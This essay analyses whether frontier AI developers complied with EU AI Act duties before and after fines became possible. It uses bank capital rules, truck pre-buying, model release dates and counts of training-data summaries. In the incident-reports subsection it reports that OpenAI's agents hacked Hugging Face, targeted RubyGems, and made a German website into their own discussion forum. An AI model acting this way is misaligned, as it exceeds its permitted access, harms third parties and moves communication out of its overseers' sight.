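**Visibility.** In theory, if lying is reliably punished, outsiders don't need to see everything, because honest firms with good news will publish it and everyone can assume the worst about the rest. La Porta and colleagues point out that the theory depends on this punishment, and they give an example of it failing. In the late 1980s the Dutch bank ABN Amro sold bonds guaranteed by a German company, Co-op AG, whose accounts legally left out 214 affiliates with debts of DM 1.5 billion. Investors bought the bonds instead of assuming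 the worst, and the price soon collapsed.

Some breaches are so obscure that outsiders don't know to look for them. One is "shadow trading", which means using inside information about one company to trade another company's shares. For example, a Disney executive who knew the company was about to launch a rival to Netflix could have bet against Netflix's shares, which fell 5% on the news. The EU and the UK forbid shadow trading, but Enriques, Lee and Romano (2025), in *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation*, found no confirmed case of enforcement when they asked specialists across Europe and searched British records. Almost none of the 200 retail investors they surveyed thought of shadow trading as a way to exploit inside information. Nobody has measured how common it is in Europe, though American studies have found plenty of it.

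It matters who receives the reward for obeying. When a country stops insider trading, all its companies can raise money more cheaply, but an insider who obeys on their own gives up a profit and gets almost nothing back. By contrast, a bank that increased its capital got the better credit rating itself.

Bank supervisors had other ways to discourage delay long before they could punish a breach of Basel III. Banks need a licence and deal with their supervisor all year, so a bank that used every month of the transition could expect awkward questions about its dividends, its bonuses and its next acquisition.

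Frontier developers resemble the banks only in some respects. A missing training-data summary is easy to spot, but developers choose their own safety tests, much as banks chose their risk models. Investors also have no standard ratio for ranking companies' precautions.

The rewards are just as uneven. Documentation and good security benefit the developer, while a training-data summary mostly helps others. Investors might favour a developer that tests its models thoroughly, but they can also see which company released the more capable model first, which is easier to value.

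When the duties began, the Commission already had other powers over Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta through competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. It can't use those laws to fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but these companies had reasons to stay on good terms with the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic had much less history with it. The AI Office couldn't stop a developer from paying a dividend, and it couldn't threaten to withdraw a developer's licence because developers don't need one.

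## Do cut-off dates make firms hurry products out or relabel them?

The Basel rules covered banks that already existed when the rules began, though banks could comply early or late. Rules about products often exempt those already on sale, either permanently or for a time. A firm can therefore avoid or postpone compliance by hurrying a product out before the cut-off, or by presenting a later product as a version of the old one.

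The AI Act gives developers two extra years to comply for models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025. This delay is worth about €15 million to the invented developer that spends €8 million a year on compliance. Because of the enforcement gap, though, a developer that expected no look-back penalties could ignore the duties until August 2026 anyway, so grandfathering saved it only the second year's spending, worth about €7 million in August 2025. If compliance instead required a single payment of €8 million, delaying it by two years would save €1.4 million.

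Some forms of grandfathering create a much stronger incentive than the AI Act's, which rewards only being on the market by a certain day. *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, a theoretical study, considers governments that hand out rights to pollute according to how much each firm has polluted before. Firms that see this coming pollute more in advance to get more rights, and may emit more than they would with no regulation at all.

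### The trucks of 2007

Economists have studied this behaviour most closely among American truck buyers. In 2001 the EPA set standards for diesel engines from the 2007 model year onwards, which cut the particulate limit by 90% and the nitrogen oxide limit by more. Older trucks could stay on the road under the old limits. The EPA expected the standards to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, but truck makers and analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000.

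Buying early also costs money. At a 10% discount rate, a haulier that buys a $100,000 truck six months before it needs one gives up about $4,900, and one that buys a year early gives up $10,000. Early purchases should therefore bunch in the last months before a new standard takes effect.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for this bunching in monthly US sales of the heaviest trucks (Class 8) from 1991 to 2015. They estimated how many trucks the industry would normally have sold, given the size of the economy, the oil price, the year and the season, and compared this with actual sales around July 2007, when they assumed the standards took effect. Sales were about 4,500 trucks a month higher than expected in the seven months before that date, and about 5,200 a month lower in the seven months after. Sales averaged 14,400 a month over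 the whole period. The rise and the fall were statistically indistinguishable in size, as one would expect if buyers changed when they bought but not how much.

The estimate is shaky, partly because oil prices rose by 66% in 2007. When the researchers counted five months on each side instead of seven, the rise shrank to 2,200 trucks a month, and with six months it grew to 7,400. They also found no similarly strong pattern around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010. They suggest the 2007 engines cost more and used technology that hauliers didn't know or trust.

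Three environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, commissioned the consultancy ERM to re-examine the evidence because the industry was arguing that new standards would make truck makers hire workers and then lay them off. *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022) found no effect on employment and "no firm basis" for concluding that the standards had materially shifted sales. The researchers compared medium and heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standards didn't cover. Truck sales were 38% higher than expected in the second half of 2006, but they weren't significantly lower in the first half of 2007. Early buying should reduce later sales, so the researchers looked for both a spike and a slump. Without the slump, they attributed the spike to something else.

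They also ran the comparison for Class 8 trucks alone, with different assumptions about when the standards began.

| Assumed start | Months compared on each side | Sales before | Sales after |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 6 | 49% higher | No significant change |
| January 2007 | 12 | 45% higher | 23% lower |
| July 2007 | 12 | 13% higher | 30% lower |
| July 2007 | 6 | No significant change | 33% lower |

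Both 12-month versions fit the theory of early buying. Freeman and colleagues doubted the theory because the spike came in 2006 and the slump in late 2007, with six unremarkable months in between. They also pointed out that businesses buy fewer trucks before a recession, and one began around the start of 2008. The comparison with cars and light trucks wouldn't remove that effect, because most buyers of those are households.

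The two studies contradict each other about the first half of 2007. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins treat it as part of the spike, while a study for the EPA, which used similar data, put sales in those months 15% below normal. Hauliers bought about 87,300 Class 8 trucks in those six months, or 14,550 a month, almost exactly the long-run average. The studies probably differ because Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins give each year its own normal level of sales and the EPA study does not. With separate levels, early 2007 can look busy just because late 2007 was so slow. A rise and a fall within one year also roughly cancel out, which weakens the symmetry as evidence.

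Even so, ERM's figures support early buying more than its conclusion does. A coming recession can't explain why heavy-truck sales rose by nearly half relative to sales of cars and light trucks in late 2006. Delivery usually took two to six months, so some buyers may have ordered old models in 2006 and received them in 2007, which would help explain the quiet months. Hauliers probably bought some trucks early, but nobody knows how many, and other estimates for Class 8 range from none to 119,000.

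Early buying doesn't necessarily cancel the benefits of a standard. Each truck bought early is dirtier than the one its owner would have bought later. But the extra trucks push freight rates down, which leads hauliers to scrap their oldest and dirtiest vehicles sooner. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins couldn't say in 2017 which effect was larger. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) found that the early purchases hardly affected emissions in 2022, fifteen years later. Early purchases distort evaluations more, because an analyst who compares sales just before a standard with sales just after it will overestimate how much the standard reduced demand.

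Sweden's car market provides clearer evidence. In December 2017 the government announced higher road taxes for polluting cars registered from July 2018. *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets* (Chen, Tebbe and Weber, 2026) found that private registrations rose by 22% and company registrations by 25% before the tax rose, then fell by almost as much. It put the environmental cost at about $28 million, nearly a fifth of the estimated lifetime benefits from the policy's effects in 2019. Dealers also registered polluting cars before they had buyers. The tax depended on the first registration date, so someone who bought one of these cars in the autumn still paid the old rate.

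### What doubt did to early buying

American hauliers now face another limit on nitrogen oxides, for the 2027 model year, and this time they have had to guess what the rule will require. ACT Research, a forecasting firm, estimated that in 2023 and 2024 they bought 40,000 to 50,000 trucks sooner than they otherwise would have, according to Clean Trucking's *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025). In March 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule. FTR, another forecaster, then removed early buying from its main forecast, and ACT reported that hauliers were waiting to see what happened.

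By the end of 2025 the trucking industry expected the EPA to keep the start date but drop or postpone a requirement for longer warranties. Lockridge (2026), in *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?*, reports that ACT's president thought this would cut the extra cost of a truck from $25,000 to about $8,000. On the earlier arithmetic, a saving of $25,000 would justify buying a $100,000 truck up to 28 months early, or 15 months early if the buyer thought the rule had an even chance of survival. A saving of $8,000 would justify buying about ten months early. Trucks cost more now, so the real periods are shorter. At least one haulage fleet, Foodliner, started much sooner, bringing its 2027 purchases forward from around the start of 2023. Its vice president wanted to avoid early faults in the new engines, saying "somebody else can work through the bugs".

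In July 2026 the EPA proposed to keep the tougher limit and ease the requirements that manufacturers blamed for high costs. Fisher (2026), in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*, reported that fleets rushed to order existing models over the summer until manufacturers had sold out their production for the year. Once the old models were sold out, fleets held back because they didn't know what a 2027 truck would cost or when they could get one, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026). Orders recovered in November although the rule was still unclear. De Lombaerde (2026), in *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon*, attributes the recovery to strong freight rates and pent-up demand. Tariffs also affected prices, so it would be wrong to attribute every swing to the EPA.

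### Model releases around 2 August 2025

If AI developers had behaved like truck buyers, they would have launched many models in late July 2025 and few in August. The table gives the public release dates of prominent models, which may differ by some days from their EU release dates.

| Date in 2025 | Developer | Model | How the developer presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | xAI | Grok 4 | New model |
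| 11 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | New model |
| 21 July | Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July version | Update |
| 28 July | Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | New model |
| 1 August | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Variant of Gemini 2.5 |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Update |
| 5 August | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | New models |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | New model |
| 12 August | Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Update |
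| 21 August | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Update |

There is no sign that firms hurried products out before the cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, five days after the cut-off, and had released two other models two days earlier. Releasing GPT-5 a week sooner might have postponed its duties by two years, but OpenAI evidently didn't think that worth doing. Google released a variant of Gemini 2.5 on 1 August, just before the cut-off, but had little reason to hurry it out because Gemini 2.5 was already on the market.

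Ten launches are too few to rule out a small effect, and a proper test would need a comparison with the same weeks in other years. Developers in a race may also be unable to launch sooner, since they already release models as soon as they can. A developer has to finish training a model before releasing it, whereas a haulier can bring a purchase forward just by ordering earlier. Some developers may also have seen no need to hurry because they expected later models to count as updates.

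### When is an updated model new?

Three days before the cut-off, the European think tank Open Future published *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025). In it, Zuzanna Warso warned that developers might classify a future "4.5" or "3.1" as an incremental update and so extend the original's grace period. The power plant owners whom the EPA sued in 1999 had kept their exemption in a similar way, by rebuilding old plants piece by piece.

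A model's name doesn't determine which side of a cut-off date it falls on. The Commission considers a model's life to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to its guidelines as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Developers then refine the model, for example by rewarding good answers. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the original developer does to the model after that run, before or after launch, is part of the same model's life and never creates a new model.

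Outsiders face a stricter test than the original developer. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and released it in June 2025. An outsider that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it in 2026 would be a provider, though its duties would cover only the modification. The original developer could use 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the same model, twice the original amount, and still have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to cover an outsider who significantly changes an older model after the cut-off, even though the older model remains exempt.

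This favours developers who improve an old model over those who start again. DeepSeek built V3.1 by further training V3, its model from December 2024, so on this reading V3.1 is still the older model. GPT-5 is harder to place, because we can't tell from its name whether OpenAI began with a new pre-training run. What counts as a new run is also debatable, for instance if a developer resumes an old one with a large amount of fresh data. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the Commission gave indicative criteria but no complete method. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, as the European Commission (2025) acknowledged when it consulted on the guidelines.

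In 2026, some months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was still assessing whether newer models came under the immediate duties, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. A developer that wanted to call its model an update therefore faced no ruling against it for most of the period between the duties starting and those powers starting. The advantage is temporary, because the exemption ends on 2 August 2027 however many updates a model has had. A developer that keeps refining an old model may also fall behind rivals that train new ones.

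In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that OpenAI had published a training-data summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the omission broke the rules depends on how OpenAI made Sol.

| How OpenAI might have made Sol | Status under the guidelines | Did Sol need its own summary in August 2026? |
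|---|---|---|
| By training Luna further, or from the same pre-training run | Same model as Luna | Probably not |
| From a separate, later pre-training run | New model | Yes |
| From a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Older model | No, not until August 2027 |

In the first case, OpenAI might still have failed to comply. The official template covers every stage of training, so a summary that described only Luna's data would be incomplete if Sol had been trained on other data. The third case seems the least likely. OpenAI published a summary for Luna, which suggests that it didn't regard the family as grandfathered, although it could have published the summary voluntarily.

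AIAL accepts that one summary may be enough if Luna is the basis for Sol and the two don't differ significantly. But it plans to treat such models as separate in future, because it considers both advanced enough to carry systemic risk. Copyright holders would learn more from separate summaries. The guidelines provide little support for this approach, since they are based on a model's origin rather than its capability.

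Other developers group their models differently. Google publishes one document for a family of Gemini models, even where their training differed. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, often with different dates for when each reached the market. An outsider can use those dates to check whether a developer treats a model as new, but would still need to know which pre-training run produced it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that information from OpenAI, but a copyright holder who wants to know what Sol was trained on has to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish.

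## What did AI developers do before and after the EU could fine them?

The training-data summary gives outsiders the best test of how developers behaved while nobody could fine them, because it has to be public. The official template is a six-page form. For each kind of data, such as text or images, the developer ticks one of three size bands and says whether the data came from public datasets, licensed material, users or other sources. The developer must also list the websites its crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) took the most data from. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that the size bands reveal little. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and most large recent models fall into it.

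Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) have counted the published summaries three times. Blankvoort and colleagues made the first count in January 2026, and AIAL published a second in August, five days after the Commission's powers began. The December figures come from *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list that AIAL keeps up to date.

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Share found | Leading developers with at least one |
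|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown | 0 of 6 |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% | 6 of 6 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% | 6 of 6 |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported on 4 March that none of the six leading developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI) had published a training data summary. The researchers had also found none when they first searched in January. In mid-2026, before enforcement began, Maynard separately found summaries for 11 models from seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, all six leading developers had published at least one.

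The six leading developers published nothing for the first seven months of the duty. All six then published something within five months of each other, around the date when fines became possible. This is the expected pattern for a public duty that is easy to meet if developers weigh the burden of complying against the penalty and don't expect to be penalized later for breaches before that date.

After August the number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one hardly changed, because developers kept releasing models without summaries and the lab identified more older models that lacked them. The December count also includes 12 Microsoft models released before August 2025, ten of them from the Phi series. Microsoft did not have to publish summaries for these 12 until August 2027. The lab had not yet graded 11 of them. In August it had graded all but one of the summaries it had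 found, so at least ten of the 41 added since then are probably for these older Microsoft models. Without the 12, the share of models with a summary in December falls to 60%.

The actual compliance rate could be lower or higher than that share. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and the list includes no Chinese models, although AIAL complained in August that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei had all recently released models without publishing summaries. Including such models would lower the share. But 14 of the 46 models on the list are Google's, and Google publishes one document for a whole family of models. If the AI Office accepts that practice, some of those 14 may not be missing summaries.

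### Which models still lack a summary?

Each new model needs a summary from the day it reaches the EU market, so the table sorts the December list by release date. It covers prominent models from the six leading developers. The dates are for public release and may differ from when the models reached the EU.

| Released | Summary found by December 2026 | No summary found |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | None | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; gpt-oss; Sora 2; Gemini 2.5 Flash Image; Veo 3.1 |
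| November and December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro; GPT-5.2; Mistral Large 3; Ministral 3 | Claude Opus 4.5; Devstral 2 |
| January to March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Nano; Mistral Small 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
| April 2026 onwards | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and later Claude models; GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra; Muse Spark; Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra; Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash |

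None of the models that these developers released in the first three months of the duty has a known summary yet. The same is true of their later 2025 models, with the main exceptions of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral's third generation of models, whose summaries came late. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published on 9 December 2025, found that Google and Mistral had described the training data of their new models in only a few lines of other documents. If no leading developer had published a summary by 4 March 2026, Google was more than three months late with Gemini 3 Pro.

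The pattern is clearest at Anthropic. Six Claude models, from Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, have no summary, while Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and all the later Claude models on the list do. Anthropic seems to have decided sometime in 2026 to document its newest models but not the older ones.

It is harder to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the missing summaries since August 2026. If they still sell these models, the Commission can fine them for the months since its powers began, without penalising them retroactively. They may regard the models as updates of ones from before August 2025, which would make the summaries due only in August 2027, though that is hard to believe of gpt-oss, which OpenAI presented as a new family. Or they may expect to retire the models before the Commission acts. Retiring a model would end the breach but wouldn't excuse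 the months since August 2026.

The list is also incomplete. It doesn't record whether a summary was found for GPT-5, OpenAI's most important model of 2025.

### Who published early?

Four of the five documents found in January came from small developers or ones committed to openness. These developers were Hugging Face, for its model SmolLM3; the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, for Apertus; SpeakLeash, a Polish volunteer group, for Bielik; and Bria AI, which trains image models on licensed pictures. The fifth was a Microsoft file for Phi-4 that resembled the template but wasn't labelled a summary. Hugging Face had released SmolLM3 in July 2025, so it could have waited until August 2027 to publish its summary.

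These developers complied more than six months before anyone could fine them, but they had unusual reasons to. Openness is part of what they offer, so publishing a summary helps them attract users. They also had less to disclose. According to Maynard, the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 all state in their summaries that they used no commercially licensed data, no data from their users and no crawlers of their own. In the earlier formula, b was probably larger than c for them, so they would have published without a penalty.

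Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can produce a summary without being overburdened, well-funded companies can too. This is convincing about the work involved, but for a large developer the main drawback may be that copyright holders could use the published summary in court. Open Future suspects that large developers are reluctant to admit that they all train on roughly the same data, which is whatever public material they can get.

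Among the large developers, those that had signed the Code of Practice did no better than those that hadn't.

| Developer | Signed the whole Code? | Summaries found by December | Judged missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | 6 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | 14 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20, including 12 for older models | 1 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 4 |
| Meta | No | 3 | 0 |
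| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | 0 |

Meta, which refused to sign, has no missing summaries on the list, and published one for Muse Spark before the Commission's powers began. Meta released far fewer models than Google in this period, so it had fewer chances to break the rule, and its record doesn't show that refusing to sign made it more obedient. Still, the Commission could infer little from a signature about whether a developer would publish its summaries on time. Signing may have reduced the pressure to do so, since the Commission had promised signatories a lenient first year.

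Chinese developers were the last to publish summaries. In August, AIAL found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December, the list had eight Chinese summaries: four from ByteDance, two from MiniMax and one each from Tencent and DeepSeek. It still had none from Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek may have been responding to the Commission's first formal requests rather than to the mere existence of its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, including companies that had published no summary. A developer that gets such a letter knows the regulator has noticed the breach. A developer that published in October may therefore have acted on a threat addressed to it,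 rather than on the general threat that prompted publication in early August.

### What does a C mean?

Most of the large developers' summaries are thin. The Dublin researchers grade each summary for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct it is) and usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it). In the method Blankvoort and colleagues describe, one researcher goes through up to 242 checks, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1, and a colleague verifies the results. The researchers then average the scores, giving more weight to important checks such as those on data sources, and convert the averages to letter grades.

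In the January study, a score of 71% earned a C+ and a score of 33% earned a D, so a summary with a C gives perhaps half of what the researchers look for.

Of the 64 summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had graded by December, 15 got a B or better for transparency and 46 got a C or C+. No summary from the six leading developers got higher than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. Every graded summary from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got a D+ for usefulness. The two summaries from the French company Pleias got an A and an A+ for transparency, and both got an A+ for usefulness.

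AIAL explained the low grades in its comments from August. Most developers wrote that they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. New versions come out regularly, so a copyright holder can't tell whether the developer had their pages. No developer named the websites it had crawled, even though the template calls for them. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so website owners can't tell which ones to block. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

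The researchers count the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers that go further than they must, so the grades are not legal verdicts. They also leave out questions that don't apply, which makes it easier for a developer with simple data to do well. Bria AI, for example, uses only licensed pictures and had little to explain. Some of the gap between Pleias's and OpenAI's grades therefore reflects what they trained on rather than how willing they were to describe it. Nobody audits the answers, so a summary with an A could still be false.

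Even so, the grades are consistent with large developers publishing summaries that looked complete but revealed little, to avoid both fines and lawsuits. A missing summary is easy to spot and hard to defend, but to fine a developer for a vague one, the Commission would have to argue that it wasn't "sufficiently detailed", as the Act requires it to be. A vague summary is therefore much less likely to lead to a fine than a missing one. It also leaves out details that copyright holders could use in a lawsuit.

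After the template came out, MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the rule on listing the top 10% of sources. This ambiguity might explain why developers listed too few websites, but not why they listed none.

### Did developers have other reasons to be late?

The AI Office published the template on 24 July 2025, only nine days before the duty began, so a delay of a few weeks would be understandable. But the law firm Slaughter and May noted at the time that the template largely followed the structure of proposals the AI Office had shown early in 2025, so developers had months to work out which information they would need. The short notice can't explain why Google had no summary for a model it launched in November.

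According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements. They may have been sincere, since a six-page form raises more legal concerns for a large developer than for a volunteer in Poland. But both companies had known about the duty since 2024, and several smaller organisations had already filled in the form.

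**Developers weren't sure which models were new.** Maynard thinks this explains most of the missing summaries, and that the developers without them were mainly relying on the extra time for older models. It may well explain some of the missing Claude summaries. But Maynard's example of a missing summary is for Anthropic's Fable 5, a 2026 model whose summary AIAL later found. Google, Mistral and OpenAI also eventually published summaries for Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.2. Unless they did so voluntarily, they accepted that the duty covered these models, and they were months late.

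**Developers may have been waiting for a rival to go first.** Open Future described them as playing a "game of chicken". The first large company to publish a full summary would have drawn the attention of journalists and copyright lawyers, while the others learned from its mistakes. This plausible account would explain why the leading developers acted at about the same time. But they could hold out only because waiting carried no penalty, and the approach of enforcement may have ended the delay.

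**Researchers got better at searching**, which is the most serious problem with the counts. There is no official register of summaries, and AIAL says it found some almost by accident, on pages belonging to Google, Anthropic and Mistral. In January the researchers found nothing from the six leading developers, then looked for others in an index of open-source AI, which made them more likely to find summaries from open developers. By August they had more experience, press coverage and a public appeal for tips. Maynard found 11 models with summaries in mid-2026 and AIAL found 39 in August, but some of the other 28 may have been online all along.

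The finding about the leading developers is more reliable than the totals. If Google or OpenAI had published a summary by January, they would surely have told Euractiv when it asked why they hadn't. The evidence is weaker for Mistral, which didn't reply. AIAL had graded 38 summaries within five days of the enforcement date. Grading each one takes two people and up to 242 checks, so many of the summaries must have been online before 2 August. This suggests that developers were preparing for the date rather than reacting to it.

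### The duties that outsiders can't see

Developers of the most advanced models carry out most of their other duties confidentially, including notifying the European Commission about their models and assessing risks. The Commission's account of the year doesn't give figures for how many models they reported or how many notifications were late.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission sent its first formal requests to only some developers of the most advanced models because it had already been in close dialogue with others. The requests asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after its release. After a year of voluntary dialogue, the Commission evidently still needed answers to these basic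 questions from some developers.

Virkkunen also said that some developers had not answered informal requests about copyright. This is the most direct evidence that at least a few companies ignored the Commission when it couldn't compel them to answer. But the Commission sent its formal requests partly to companies that had been unhelpful, so those requests can't show what most companies did.

Mätzler, the developers' lawyer, writes that the first requests show the office expected developers to have checked by August whether their models were general-purpose or carried systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed an EU representative. All of these steps were due in August 2025 for new models. Mätzler says that developers "could prepare" in the time before enforcement, which suggests that some people in the industry treated the enforcement date as the real deadline.

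#### Incident reports

OpenAI's incident reports are the best-documented part of the confidential record. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about its models' hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the Act may not cover future ones.

OpenAI was slower with two other incidents. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report on this. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act requires developers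 to report "serious" incidents without undue delay but doesn't clearly define how serious they must be, so OpenAI may have believed it had nothing to report.

The other incident involved a German-language website that OpenAI's agents had turned into a discussion forum for themselves. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI hadn't reported this one either. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had, and calls this the first serious incident report of the enforcement era. If it was the first, OpenAI must have reported the Hugging Face hack before 2 August, when the EU gained the power to fine it for not reporting.

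That would be a rare documented case of a leading developer carrying out a confidential duty before the EU could fine it. It is a weak example, though, because the hack was already public or about to become so, and the Commission would have its powers within weeks. The incident in May is a better test of what OpenAI did without outside scrutiny, but only if OpenAI knew about it at the time.

#### Companies' safety documents

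Several developers took precautions before the duty existed. In May 2025, Anthropic followed its own policy in applying stricter security to Claude Opus 4 and adding safeguards against its use to make weapons. The duty didn't begin until August, so Anthropic couldn't have been complying with it yet, though the company may have been preparing to.

xAI's behaviour fits the EU calendar better. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. At the end of July it signed the Code's safety chapter. On 20 August, less than three weeks after the duty began, it published a framework for managing risks and a document describing Grok 4's safety tests. The Act gave xAI until August 2027 to comply for Grok 4, so criticism may have mattered more than the law. But xAI had no reason to fear a fine that month, and it published anyway.

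Two independent scorecards show little change in the first months after the duty began. The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade developers' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index*. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Meta and xAI stayed at D. The index also covers matters outside the Act, such as plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans, and its criteria changed slightly between editions, so a one-step rise is too small to attribute to the EU.

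The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers had made the index more demanding, which may explain part of the drop, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a general improvement in openness after August 2025.

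#### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

A much broader study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), looked for signs that people who publish AI models care about the Act at all. It searched everything that Hugging Face users had created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission's powers began. Two people read and classified every match.

Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million descriptive pages (0.033%) mentioned the Act. Most of the mentions were short statements that the model complied or that its users were responsible for complying, and they rarely explained how. Nine pages claimed that the Act didn't apply. The owner of one had mistaken the Commission's rule of thumb of 10²³ operations for a threshold in the Act. Users alleged 15 violations in the discussion sections, but ten of the allegations came from one person, whom others had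 reported for spam.

In one discussion, the developer of the Stable Diffusion image models said it had retired two old versions partly to get ahead of requirements expected in 2026. It seems to have been planning for that year rather than for 2025, when the duties began.

This study provides little evidence about frontier developers. The great majority of the pages describe small or modified models and datasets that the duties don't cover. Developers can also comply without naming the Act, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched for explicit mentions, so they would have missed a good training-data summary that didn't contain one. But they contrast the lack of mentions with the EU's data protection law, which people commonly name when they document how they comply with it. A year after the duties began, people publishing models were not routinely mentioning the Act in their documentation.

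### Two dates but no control group

The studies of truck sales and of the EPA's pandemic policy compared firms or products that a rule affected more with those it affected less. Such a comparison is difficult here because the Act covers all the leading developers, so nobody can observe similar developers without the duty.

Comparing the two August dates is a partial substitute. The duty began in August 2025 without a penalty, and a year later the penalty was added while the duty stayed the same. The leading developers did not change what they published after the first date, though they should have if the duty alone was enough to move them. Open Future found that OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were largely in line with those for earlier models. Around the second date, all six developers published summaries.

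That makes the prospect of enforcement the most likely cause, but it doesn't prove it. The companies may also have just needed more time. If a large company needs nine months to trace its data, agree on the wording and get its lawyers' approval, it would have published its summary in the spring or summer of 2026 even without the threat of a fine. The missing summaries from 2025 count against this explanation, because a company that had learned how to fill in the form could have done so for its older models too. But those summaries would also be missing if the companies considered the older models exempt.

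Pressure from outsiders grew over the same months. Euractiv wrote about the missing summaries in January and March, the Dublin researchers began to publish grades, and the AI Office was asking questions in private. A developer may have published to avoid embarrassment, or to please officials it expected to deal with for years. Outsiders can't make even this rough comparison of dates for the confidential duties, because only the AI Office knows when developers notified it and what they sent.

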